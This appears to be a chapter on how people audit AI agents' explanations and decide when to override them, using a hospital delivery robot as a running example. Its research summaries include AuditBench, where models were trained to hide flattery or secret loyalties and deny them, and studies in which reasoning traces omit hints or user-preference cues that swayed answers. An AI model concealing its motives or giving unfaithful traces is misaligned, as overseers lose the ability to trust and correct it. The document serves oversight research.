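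If a flaw can be described in one sentence, a script can also search for it. The team wrote a script to look for predicted rises in base health in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent predicted a rise just before it lost, sometimes of more than 10%. The likely cause is that the agent usually won late in training, so it rarely saw its own bases close to collapse. The suggested remedy is more training on those situations. However, the script covered only lost games, so its results can't show whether the error helped to cause the defeats or is just as common in victories.

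The case study has no comparison group, and its reviewers had built the system. It also depended on an agent that plans in terms people can understand, such as soldiers and base health. Lam and colleagues warn that agents whose internal states have no such meaning will be much harder to check.

More importantly for the hospital, this kind of check catches only impossible beliefs. If the delivery robot's plan has the battery at 30% by the lift and 34% at the ward, with no charger on the way, a porter can see that something is wrong. The belief that route A brings an average of 0.4 collisions per mealtime run is false but possible, so the check misses it. One run with a collision wouldn't refute it either, because if collisions occur independently, about a third of runs would include at least one even if 0.4 were correct. Over 20 mealtime runs, though, the robot's figure implies about 8 collisions,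 while the true rate of 0.8 implies about 16. If 0.4 were correct, 16 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs the search tree to find the battery error and a tally of outcomes to find the collision error.

### Giving reviewers a procedure

The Oregon State University group that built this agent also had 22 students without training in AI assess it (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*). Half of the students saw the tree, and the other half saw only the value of each immediate action. The students with the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. Those with the tree also reported nine flaws or points of confusion, compared with four from the others.

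The researchers noticed that participants had to work out how to assess the agent while also working out how it makes decisions. To spare them the first task, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s for training exercises. Hospitals and fire services have since used versions of the Army's method to review people's work. The AI version has seven steps, shown here with the robot as an example.

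| Step | Question | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | Review six trips from last week, including two with collisions |
| 2. Explain the objectives | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Deliver quickly, avoid collisions, stay out of patients' rooms |
| 3. Review what should happen | What does the reviewer think the agent should do? | "It's lunchtime, so take route B" |
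| 4. Identify what happened | What did the agent do? | It took route A and hit a trolley |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it happen? | The robot expected 0.4 collisions |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Would the reviewer let the agent decide this, and what should change? | Not at mealtimes; check the collision figure |
| 7. Learn from the whole review | What went well, what went badly, what should be different? | Night trips are fine, and mealtime forecasts are too low |

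A facilitator takes the reviewer through steps 3 to 6 for each decision or short run of decisions. In the original study, reviewers had to state their expectations before watching, and give their own account of events before seeing the agent's explanation. Reviewers find it harder to go along with a plausible explanation after writing down a different one.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure in a controlled experiment. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. A coin toss assigned 33 to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Both groups watched the same game, saw the same explanations and looked for faults at the same two decisions. The explanations contained ten faults. Five were impossible or wrong predictions of the next state, and five were wrong estimates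 of who would win. All ten came from errors the agent had made, but the researchers exaggerated some of them after people in trial runs had rarely noticed them.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (faults found per problem reported) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The researchers gave credit both for marking the right place and for describing the fault, with half marks for a partial description. People with the procedure did better on all ten faults, and their average recall was about three times as high as that of people without it. The paper says they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure, 5.889, is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

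The group that used the procedure also had higher precision, so it did not find more faults simply by calling everything a fault. It took longer, however, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the extra time, although a procedure that keeps people looking for longer may be worth having for that reason alone. Both groups had to predict the agent's move, so the result does not show that predicting helps. The other group lacked the questions about why the agent acted and what should change, the rule to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and the box for labelling each problem.

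Even with the procedure, reviewers missed about three-quarters of the faults, and most of the problems they reported did not match a fault. A hospital that used it would need several reviewers and an engineer to check what they found. Sessions lasted two hours, which Khanna and colleagues think was too short. Reviewers who wrote labels such as "bad prediction" or "nexus health" (a nexus is a base) tended to find more faults than those who wrote "first row" or "problem2". Naming the type of error may have helped them recognise the next one, or better reviewers may have written better labels.

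### Changing the scene and asking for more

Many agents have no search tree to inspect. A network that turns a picture straight into an action makes no predictions that a reviewer could check against the rules. But the reviewer can still ask what change to the picture would make the agent act differently.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) describes a system that draws game screens on which an agent would choose a different action. One network compresses the original screen into a code that leaves out which action the agent chose. Another rebuilds the screen from that code and the agent's probabilities for each action. When the researchers change those probabilities, the second network produces a similar screen on which the agent would prefer another action. People see the two screens side by side, with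 the differences highlighted.

The researchers trained two agents to play Space Invaders and hid one agent's own ship from it. Both scored about the same. Thirty people without expertise in machine learning watched each agent play a full game, and 17 of them (57%) picked out the flawed one. They then studied 20 sets of images, ten per agent, and noted on each what the agent seemed to pay attention to. After that, 27 (90%) picked out the flawed agent. Nobody had correctly named what it was blind to before studying the images, but 60% could afterwards. The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images. Its position didn't affect what the agent did, so the system that produced the images left it unchanged.

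Another 30 people saw real screens instead of generated ones. For each original screen, the researchers searched 25 million frames of play for the closest one in which the agent had acted differently. The real screens didn't help. Correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, a change that was not statistically significant, and only 17% of participants named the flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The closest real screen often differed from the original in many ways at once, and sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the one fact that mattered. The generated images were slightly blurry, but they were more useful for finding the fault because they showed a single relevant change.

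This comparison also shows that a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement, because both groups answered twice and only one group improved. But the task was easier than a real review. Participants knew that one of two agents had a malfunction, and they had a list of four objects it might be blind to. The generated images sometimes leave out small objects such as bullets, so a reviewer could miss a fault that involves one. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) later found again that counterfactual images can help people understand an agent's strategy, but its user study also found shortcomings in the images.

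For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a camera image of the corridor next to a copy with the smallest change that would send the robot down route B. An added trolley would be reassuring, but if only the lights are brighter, the robot is relying on the wrong cue.

In that experiment the researchers' software, not the participants, chose the screens. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets reviewers choose what to see by using menus to describe how a clip should begin and end, and what should stay the same or change in between. The system turns this description into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and searches the recorded behaviour for matching clips. A hospital reviewer might ask for trips that begin at the lift at lunchtime and end with the robot stationary.

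The researchers tested this on a simulated driving agent that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight could ask for clips, and five could only watch a fixed set of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Everyone saw two examples of the fault, made a first guess, and then tried to confirm or refute it.

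| Average score out of 3 | First guess | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clips | 1.0 | 1.88 |
| Fixed series | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The group with the fixed series started out ahead and then got worse. Three of its five members had the right trigger and gave it up for a vaguer one. They couldn't ask for the clips that would have tested it, such as the car above another one in a different lane. In the group that could ask for clips, four of the eight ended with exactly the right trigger, compared with one of the five. These numbers are weak evidence because the groups were so small, and Amitai and colleagues did not run a statistical test on the difference in first guesses. The participants' behaviour is better evidence than their scores, since six of the eight who could ask for clips revised their first idea and only one of the other five did.

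Asking for clips also has limits. The menus contain only features that an expert has added, and the search can return only past events. If the robot has never met a stretcher on route A, no clip can show what it would do.

### Comparing explanations with no explanation

These studies all use different agents, faults and measures, so their results don't show which kind of explanation finds the most faults. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a common test, EvalXRL, in which the reviewer is a language-model agent that writes code. The researchers would break an agent on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre read 5°C too high. The coding agent would get the broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, which it could use as often as it liked within a budget.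 It would then attempt a repair, and the repaired agent's performance P would give the score:

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. At mealtimes the delivery robot takes route A at a true cost of 16, and a robot with correct beliefs would take B at a cost of 15. If a repair makes the delivery robot take B half the time, the average cost is 15.5 and the score is 0.5.

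The key comparison is with a coding agent that has no explanation method. If that agent scores 0.4, the explanations have added only 0.1. Another coding agent gets a plain description of the fault, and its score roughly indicates the best that any explanation could do. The researchers also plan to report scores without the cut-off at 0, because a repair can make the robot's behaviour worse. For example, a repair that sent the robot down route C, at a cost of 19, would score −3.

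Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will do harm in at least one case, by drawing attention to a symptom that is real but not the cause. Their August 2026 paper presents a design without results, and no follow-up appears to have come out by early October. The scores would also apply to coding agents, which read text and numbers differently from how a nurse reads a chart. The researchers suggest a small study with people to see how far people and agents agree.

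Their caution about explanations comes partly from two tests on language models, both published earlier in 2026. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts and a hidden rule. Some models also learned to explain the true rule, some to give a false one confidently, and the rest learned no explanation. An investigating language model received ten of a trained model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool that examines that model's internals, and had to predict the remaining decisions.

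When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the question, not which ones influenced the answer most.

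In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by training hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, into 56 models and then training the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
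|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model to write many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

Some tools that found good evidence when the researchers tested them separately did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or saw the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. People who look for faults in a search tree without a procedure may have similar trouble. The last two rows of the table fit that explanation, since both use the same prompting methods and differ only in the help given in using them. However, most of the gain from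 that help came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and the gain was much smaller for models trained on example conversations.

These percentages concern hidden loyalties, not false beliefs about trolleys, so they don't carry over to a hospital robot, but the need for a baseline does. Of the studies of people in this section, only the one with Space Invaders measured how well reviewers did without any explanation, and they did no better with the real screens. A tool's usefulness can also depend on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that looks for biases planted in medical language models. All three of the tools that examine a model's internals helped the agent with racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the agent's recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

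## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

Some of the small language models in *Pando* confidently gave false reasons for their decisions, as they had been trained to do. Explanations can also be false without such training. Many explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the decision. To draw a heat map, for example, a program alters small patches of a camera image, or calculates how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, and colours in the areas that affect the output most. The network doesn't use the map to make its decision, so an error in the map wouldn't change the decision.

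A written reasoning trace has a different weakness. The model that makes the decision also writes the trace, but the trace is an output, like the answer. It may leave out information the model used and include considerations that did not affect the decision.

Suppose the delivery robot takes route A during the afternoon rest hour and gives the reason "the corridor was empty". That is plausible, because a porter might say the same. But if the robot's network predicts empty corridors from dim light, the faithful explanation is "the lights were low". This sounds much less convincing, but it would lead an operator to the fault. Asking people how convincing they find an explanation therefore can't show whether it is true.

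### Changing one factor

An experiment can show it, at least for one factor at a time.

1. Work out what the explanation implies about a factor, as a number if possible.
2. Choose a change to that factor that leaves everything else as it was.
3. Write down what the agent should do after the change if the explanation is faithful.
4. Run the agent in the changed situation.
5. Compare the result with the prediction.

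The prediction has to come before the run, because almost any result can look consistent with an explanation afterwards.

According to the robot's cost table, the four patients' rooms on route A add 2 to the route's cost. If an engineer reclassifies those rooms as public on the robot's map, the cost of A should fall from 14 to 12, and its lead over B should grow from 1 to 3. The robot would take A with or without this change, so watching one run can't show whether it uses the table's numbers to choose. Reading the new lead off the table can't show this either, because the program that draws the table would subtract 2 whether or not the robot uses those numbers.

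The engineer can instead measure the lead through the robot's choices, by raising the travel time it expects on route A until it switches to B. With the rooms private, it should switch once A takes more than 11 minutes, and with the rooms public, once A takes more than 13. If the threshold with public rooms is 12, the rooms count half as much as they do in the table. If it is still 11, they don't affect the choice. If the agent chooses with some randomness, the engineer needs several runs at each setting.

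The hard part is changing only one thing. If the robot predicts more people around public rooms, the new label will also raise its collision estimate, and the switching point will move for two reasons. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses the term "fat-hand" for interventions like this, which unintentionally alter other relevant parts of the situation.

### Heat maps of game-playing agents

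Atrey and her colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how often researchers run such tests. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used saliency maps as evidence. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of the screen that matter most to the agent's choice. Forty of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with any further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such explanations themselves, in editable versions of two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap, or tunnel, in the wall lets the ball through to the top layers. The map lit up around the tunnel, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. But the highlight faded when the researchers moved the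 wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

In the maze game Amidar, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers overwrote the score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. So the agent depended on the score display, but the map didn't show how, or which changes would do the most harm.

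The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because they seemed to be highlighted more than distant ones. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and highlighting was close to zero for all five.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Part of the problem is that blurring or masking a patch of the screen can produce an image the game would never show, and the agent's response to it may have little to do with normal play. However, the experiments covered only one kind of agent in two games. The Breakout test also measured the map rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it shows that the map is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels but leaves open whether the agent does so.

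### Planted faults and what people make of them

Researchers can test explanation methods more directly by planting a fault and checking whether the explanation reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 heat-map methods on image classifiers this way. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale.

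| Planted fault | What the heat maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut in the background, such as every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo | The background stood out | Wavered, with median ratings of 2 or 3 |
| Wrong labels on some training images | Much the same maps as with correct labels | Rejected the classifier because its predictions were wrong |
| Random numbers in place of learned weights | Much the same maps, with some methods | Rejected it for the same reason |
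| Images of a kind the classifier had not learned | Maps that looked similar to those of a suitable classifier | Rejected it for the same reason |

Randomizing a network's weights tests an explanation by changing one factor in the network instead of in its input. When researchers scrambled a network's upper layers, methods such as guided backpropagation still produced nearly the same saliency map, so their maps can't depend on what those layers had learned.

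The maps revealed the background shortcut better than any other fault, but testers were least firm in rejecting the classifier that had it. Most noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the classifier. For the other faults, they relied mainly on the predicted labels, which they could see were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that testers may have relied on the labels because people already know what dogs look like, and that they might depend more on the maps in an unfamiliar field.

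In that work, the researchers knew about the shortcut and looked at images that contained it. An engineer who inherits a robot usually has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested what happens without them in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers of X-rays and dog breeds to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Heat maps marked the tag in images that had one, but did not reliably reveal the fault in images without it. They did badly with the blur whether or not the image contained it. They also produced false alarms by highlighting tags that a sound classifier did not use.

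Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides heat maps, some participants saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a tag. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning |
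|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered people's ratings of the faulty model to the middle of the scale, so people had some doubts about it but did not reject it. Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected it. The training images didn't help people tell the two models apart.

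The robot's dim light is more like the blur than the tag, because a heat map has no single spot to highlight. An engineer would first have to suspect the lighting, and could then test it by turning the lights up.

Later work is more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares how well different kinds of explanation reveal shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) suggests testing the methods on the model in question before choosing one. On a classifier with a planted shortcut, its tests rated a smoothed and squared version of a common heat-map method as more promising for finding the fault than the plain version. Some tools also helped with the blind Space Invaders agent and, slightly, with the *Pando* models.

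### How often reasoning traces mention what mattered

People who supervise language-model agents often rely on the written trace. Researchers also test traces by changing one factor. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

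*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known measurement, a 2025 study at Anthropic by Chen and colleagues. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions on general and scientific knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the cases he could assess, and acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size predicted little of the difference. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

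| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, so the rise from 25% to 69.7% should not be read as a year of progress. Young attributes the gap between the model's two scores to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the judge. Young's rates above come from one language model that read all the traces. When he used keyword matching, with a panel of three other models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. The rate for the professor hint rose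 from 53.9% to 97.3%, which moved it from one of the lowest categories to the highest.

Which part of the output the operator reads may matter more than any of this. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An operator who sees only the model's final answer would not know that the hint had played a part.

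Multiple-choice questions can also make traces look less faithful than they are. With four options, an unsure model may pick the hinted answer by chance, and a trace that leaves out the hint is then accurate. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counting only switches to the hinted wrong answer.

Agents rarely receive hints in such a convenient form. Suppose a language model that dispatches the hospital's robots opens an email thread with a tool and reads that the ward manager hates late deliveries. It may start favouring route A while its trace covers only corridor lengths. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave the models questions, such as how a county board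 should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. This evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

They also set a stricter standard, under which the trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not just mention those views. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when the same text came in a message. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop from message to tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. A second judge gave every model higher rates but confirmed both patterns.

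The rate alone doesn't tell an operator how much goes unrecorded, because that also depends on how often the agent follows the cue:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records it)

If half of the dispatcher's decisions follow the manager's preference and the traces record it in 40% of those cases, the operator misses it in 30% of all decisions (0.5 × 0.6). Gema and colleagues also tried a system prompt asking models to attribute relevant information to its source. The prompt narrowed the gap between message and tool for seven of the 15 models, but sometimes only because the traces became less complete for messages.

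All of these tests check for one planted factor, so even a rate of 90% doesn't mean that the rest of the trace is true. A complementary test changes the trace itself. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot from task to task. If the dispatcher still picks route A after someone changes "A is shorter" to "A is longer" in its trace, that sentence was not the reason for its choice.

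### Reading too much into a correct explanation

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead, because people draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time. One was a chart of each factor's contribution to the score, another showed the smallest changes that would lead to a different result, and the last was a curve showing how the score would change if a single factor changed.

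The participants mostly read the charts correctly, but they made mistakes when the researchers asked for something a chart didn't contain. All nine used the slope or shape of the curves to judge which factors had mattered most, which neither can show. Four used the contributions to infer which way a factor should change. One of them reasoned that because three factors had contributed negatively, their values must be too low. But a negative contribution describes the current value and doesn't show what a higher one would do.

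Showing people all three charts side by side didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to pick a favourite chart and use the others to confirm what they already thought. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with the right chart often failed too, because it never told people why their earlier reading was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that, when someone asks a question the current chart can't answer, explains why not and shows a chart that can. They tested it on 316 people, each of whom saw either contributions or curves. A third got the chart with a short note, a third got a chatbot that only explained the chart's limits, and a third got the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

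| Correctly answered "cannot tell" | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, which suggests that the chatbot did not just teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. With the contributions chart, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. The test came straight after the practice, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown. Even the best group missed more than a third of the unsupported conclusions.

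The robot's cost table is easy to misread in similar ways. A nurse who sees 0.4 expected collisions for a night run might assume that the same figure applies at lunchtime, or that someone has checked it against the accident log. The table could include a note that its figures are the robot's estimates for this trip only, along with the accident log for the same route and hour.

### When an explanation fails the test

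If the switching point stays at 11 minutes after the engineer reclassifies the rooms, the cost table doesn't truly explain the robot's choice. The engineer could then replace the robot's policy with one whose decision rule is also its explanation. A planner that adds up the costs in the table and picks the option with the lowest total can't choose for reasons outside the table, although its estimates may still be wrong. For language models, Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues. The model translates a question into program code or another formal notation, and solving the problem in that form produces the answer. This makes the solving step faithful by construction, but it doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which can't be translated into formal notation. A dispatcher could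 use the method to compare route times but probably not to interpret the manager's emails.

Where replacement isn't possible, the engineer can test behaviour instead of relying on explanations. The switching points of 11 and 13 minutes would show that the robot counts each of the four rooms as half a minute, even without a cost table. But such tests depend on choosing the right factors to vary, and ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations.

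A failed explanation can still help narrow these down. Atrey and colleagues recommend turning a saliency map into a hypothesis with three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has learned about it, and what the agent does as a result. If a heat map of the robot's camera image highlights the ceiling lights, the engineer could suppose that the robot has learned to treat dim lights as a sign of an empty corridor, and so takes route A. She can test this in an afternoon by running the same trip with the lights on and off.

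## Deciding when human judgement should prevail

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* examines whether formulas or experts are better at predicting what people will do. One of its examples is still the usual starting point for thinking about overrides. A formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the observer should ignore its prediction.

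Like Meehl's observer, the operator who hears about the collapsed patient on route A is sure of the fact, and its effect on the trip is obvious. But many weaker reasons can feel just as compelling. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research on experts who could see a formula's prediction and depart from it. It concluded that people who are free to do this find too many exceptions, so they are wrong more often than right when they depart from the formula.

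### When overriding pays

Wrong overrides can outnumber right ones and still be worth it, because a good override might prevent an injury while a bad one costs four minutes. To compare them, let q be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong. Let h be the chance that the operator overrides a wrong decision, and f the chance that she overrides a right one. A good override gains G on average and a bad one loses L. The average effect of her overrides, per decision the agent makes, is then

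q h G − (1 − q) f L

and this is positive when

G / L > (1 − q) f / (q h)

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator overrides 60% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong and she overrides 30 of them. The other 950 are right and she overrides 95 of those. About three in four of her overrides are therefore mistaken, although she is six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. Her overrides improve outcomes overall only if a good override gains more than about 3.2 times (95/30) what a bad one loses.

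An explanation that helps her catch more errors can make this worse. Suppose it makes her more suspicious in general, so that h rises to 80% and f to 20%.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions she overrides | 30 | 40 |
| Right decisions she overrides | 95 | 190 |
| Share of overrides that are mistaken | 76% | 83% |
| Overriding pays if G is more than | 3.2 × L | 4.75 × L |

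The explanation adds 10 good overrides and 95 bad ones, so it is an improvement only if G is more than 9.5 times L. If G is 6 times L, for example, her overrides have a net benefit with or without the explanation, but the benefit is larger without it.

Explanations don't always have this effect. In the route-planning experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, people with explanations rejected more of the bad plans and fewer of the good ones. The important measure is the ratio of h to f, which falls from 6 to 4 in the table. A study that reports only how many errors people caught leaves out f, so readers can't calculate the ratio.

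Switching the delivery robot from route A to route B lowers the true cost from 16 to 15 at mealtimes but raises it by 1 at night. G and L are therefore equal, so an operator who overrides 60% of the robot's wrong decisions (h) and 10% of its right ones (f) does harm unless the robot is wrong more than one time in seven. She can meet that condition by considering overrides only at mealtimes, when route A is always wrong and she has no right decisions to overturn.

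The condition also assumes that an operator who is right to override the robot then chooses the right action. With two options, rejecting the wrong one is enough, but the robot has three routes. If an operator correctly rejects A at lunchtime but sends the robot down C, the cost rises from 16 to 19. Choosing B lowers the cost by only 1, while choosing C raises it by 3, so her correct rejections of A reduce the average cost only if she chooses B more than three-quarters of the time.

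### Using the operator's intention as a clue

That operator is wrong about route C but right that route A has a problem. If the robot obeys her, it gets her bad choice, and if it ignores her, it loses her warning. Causal reinforcement learning, which combines trial-and-error learning with the mathematics of cause and effect, offers a third option. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes policies that take a decision maker's intended action into account before choosing an action. It proposes these policies for decision makers who have biases, but the same reasoning applies when a person supplies the intention and a machine chooses the action.

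Suppose heavy trolley traffic affects half of the robot's trips, and its sensors can't detect the traffic from the lift. The operator can hear the trolleys, perhaps without realising she is listening for them. She would choose A when it is quiet, but when it is busy she becomes cautious and would choose C.

| Who decides | Quiet trips | Busy trips | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot alone, always taking A | 14 | 16 | 15 |
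| The operator, whose choice stands | 14 (A) | 19 (C) | 16.5 |
| The robot, using her choice as a clue | 14 (A) | 15 (B) | 14.5 |

The robot does best when it asks which route she would take, then takes A if she says A and B if she says C. It never takes route C, but her preference for C is its only sign that the corridor is busy.

An ordinary learning agent compares E[Y | do(a)] for each action, where Y is the cost of the trip and do(a) means taking route a whatever the circumstances. For route A this is 15, the average over quiet and busy trips. The alternative is to compare

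E[Y_a | I = i]

which is the expected cost of taking route a on those trips where the operator was about to choose i. For route A it is 14 when she intends A and 16 when she intends C. Bareinboim and colleagues class such quantities as counterfactual, because they concern what one action would have brought about in cases where the decision maker was inclined to take another.

A log of ordinary overrides can't supply these numbers. It shows how route C performed on the trips where the operator insisted on it, but not how B would have performed on those trips. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a form of randomisation for making this comparison. In the hospital, the robot would record which route the operator intends to use and then sometimes take a different one, chosen at random from those that everyone accepts as safe. But asking before every trip would defeat much of the purpose of an autonomous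 robot, and Bareinboim and colleagues treat the trade-off between optimality and autonomy as a planning problem in its own right.

The method gains nothing if the operator's intention depends only on things the robot already takes into account. If she says C whenever the clock shows noon, and the robot has a clock and has learned from it, the robot learns nothing new from her answer. So the argument for human intuition depends on whether people's choices carry information that the system's inputs lack, and researchers can measure that.

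### Hotline workers with wrong scores

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice when a system is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the system flags the case, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so some scores workers saw were too low or too high.

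In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of the flagged cases and 57% of those whose recalculated score did not justify the flag. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

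The workers did more than reproduce the corrected score. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. For the underestimated cases in that middle range, more than half of the investigations led to services, compared with 15% for the other cases.

The result for unjustified flags is less impressive. Workers overrode 43% of them, but they also overrode 34% of all flags. If every override of a justified flag were a mistake, h would be only slightly higher than f. That assumption is probably too harsh, because workers may have good reasons to leave a high-risk case alone, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate and may be wrong about a child.

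De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why workers caught so many of the low scores. Workers could still hear the call and open the original records, which still contained the missing history. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and it is unclear whether people who started later would do as well. The score came without an explanation, and the researchers think one could have helped or hurt. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have looked complete enough that workers stopped opening the records.

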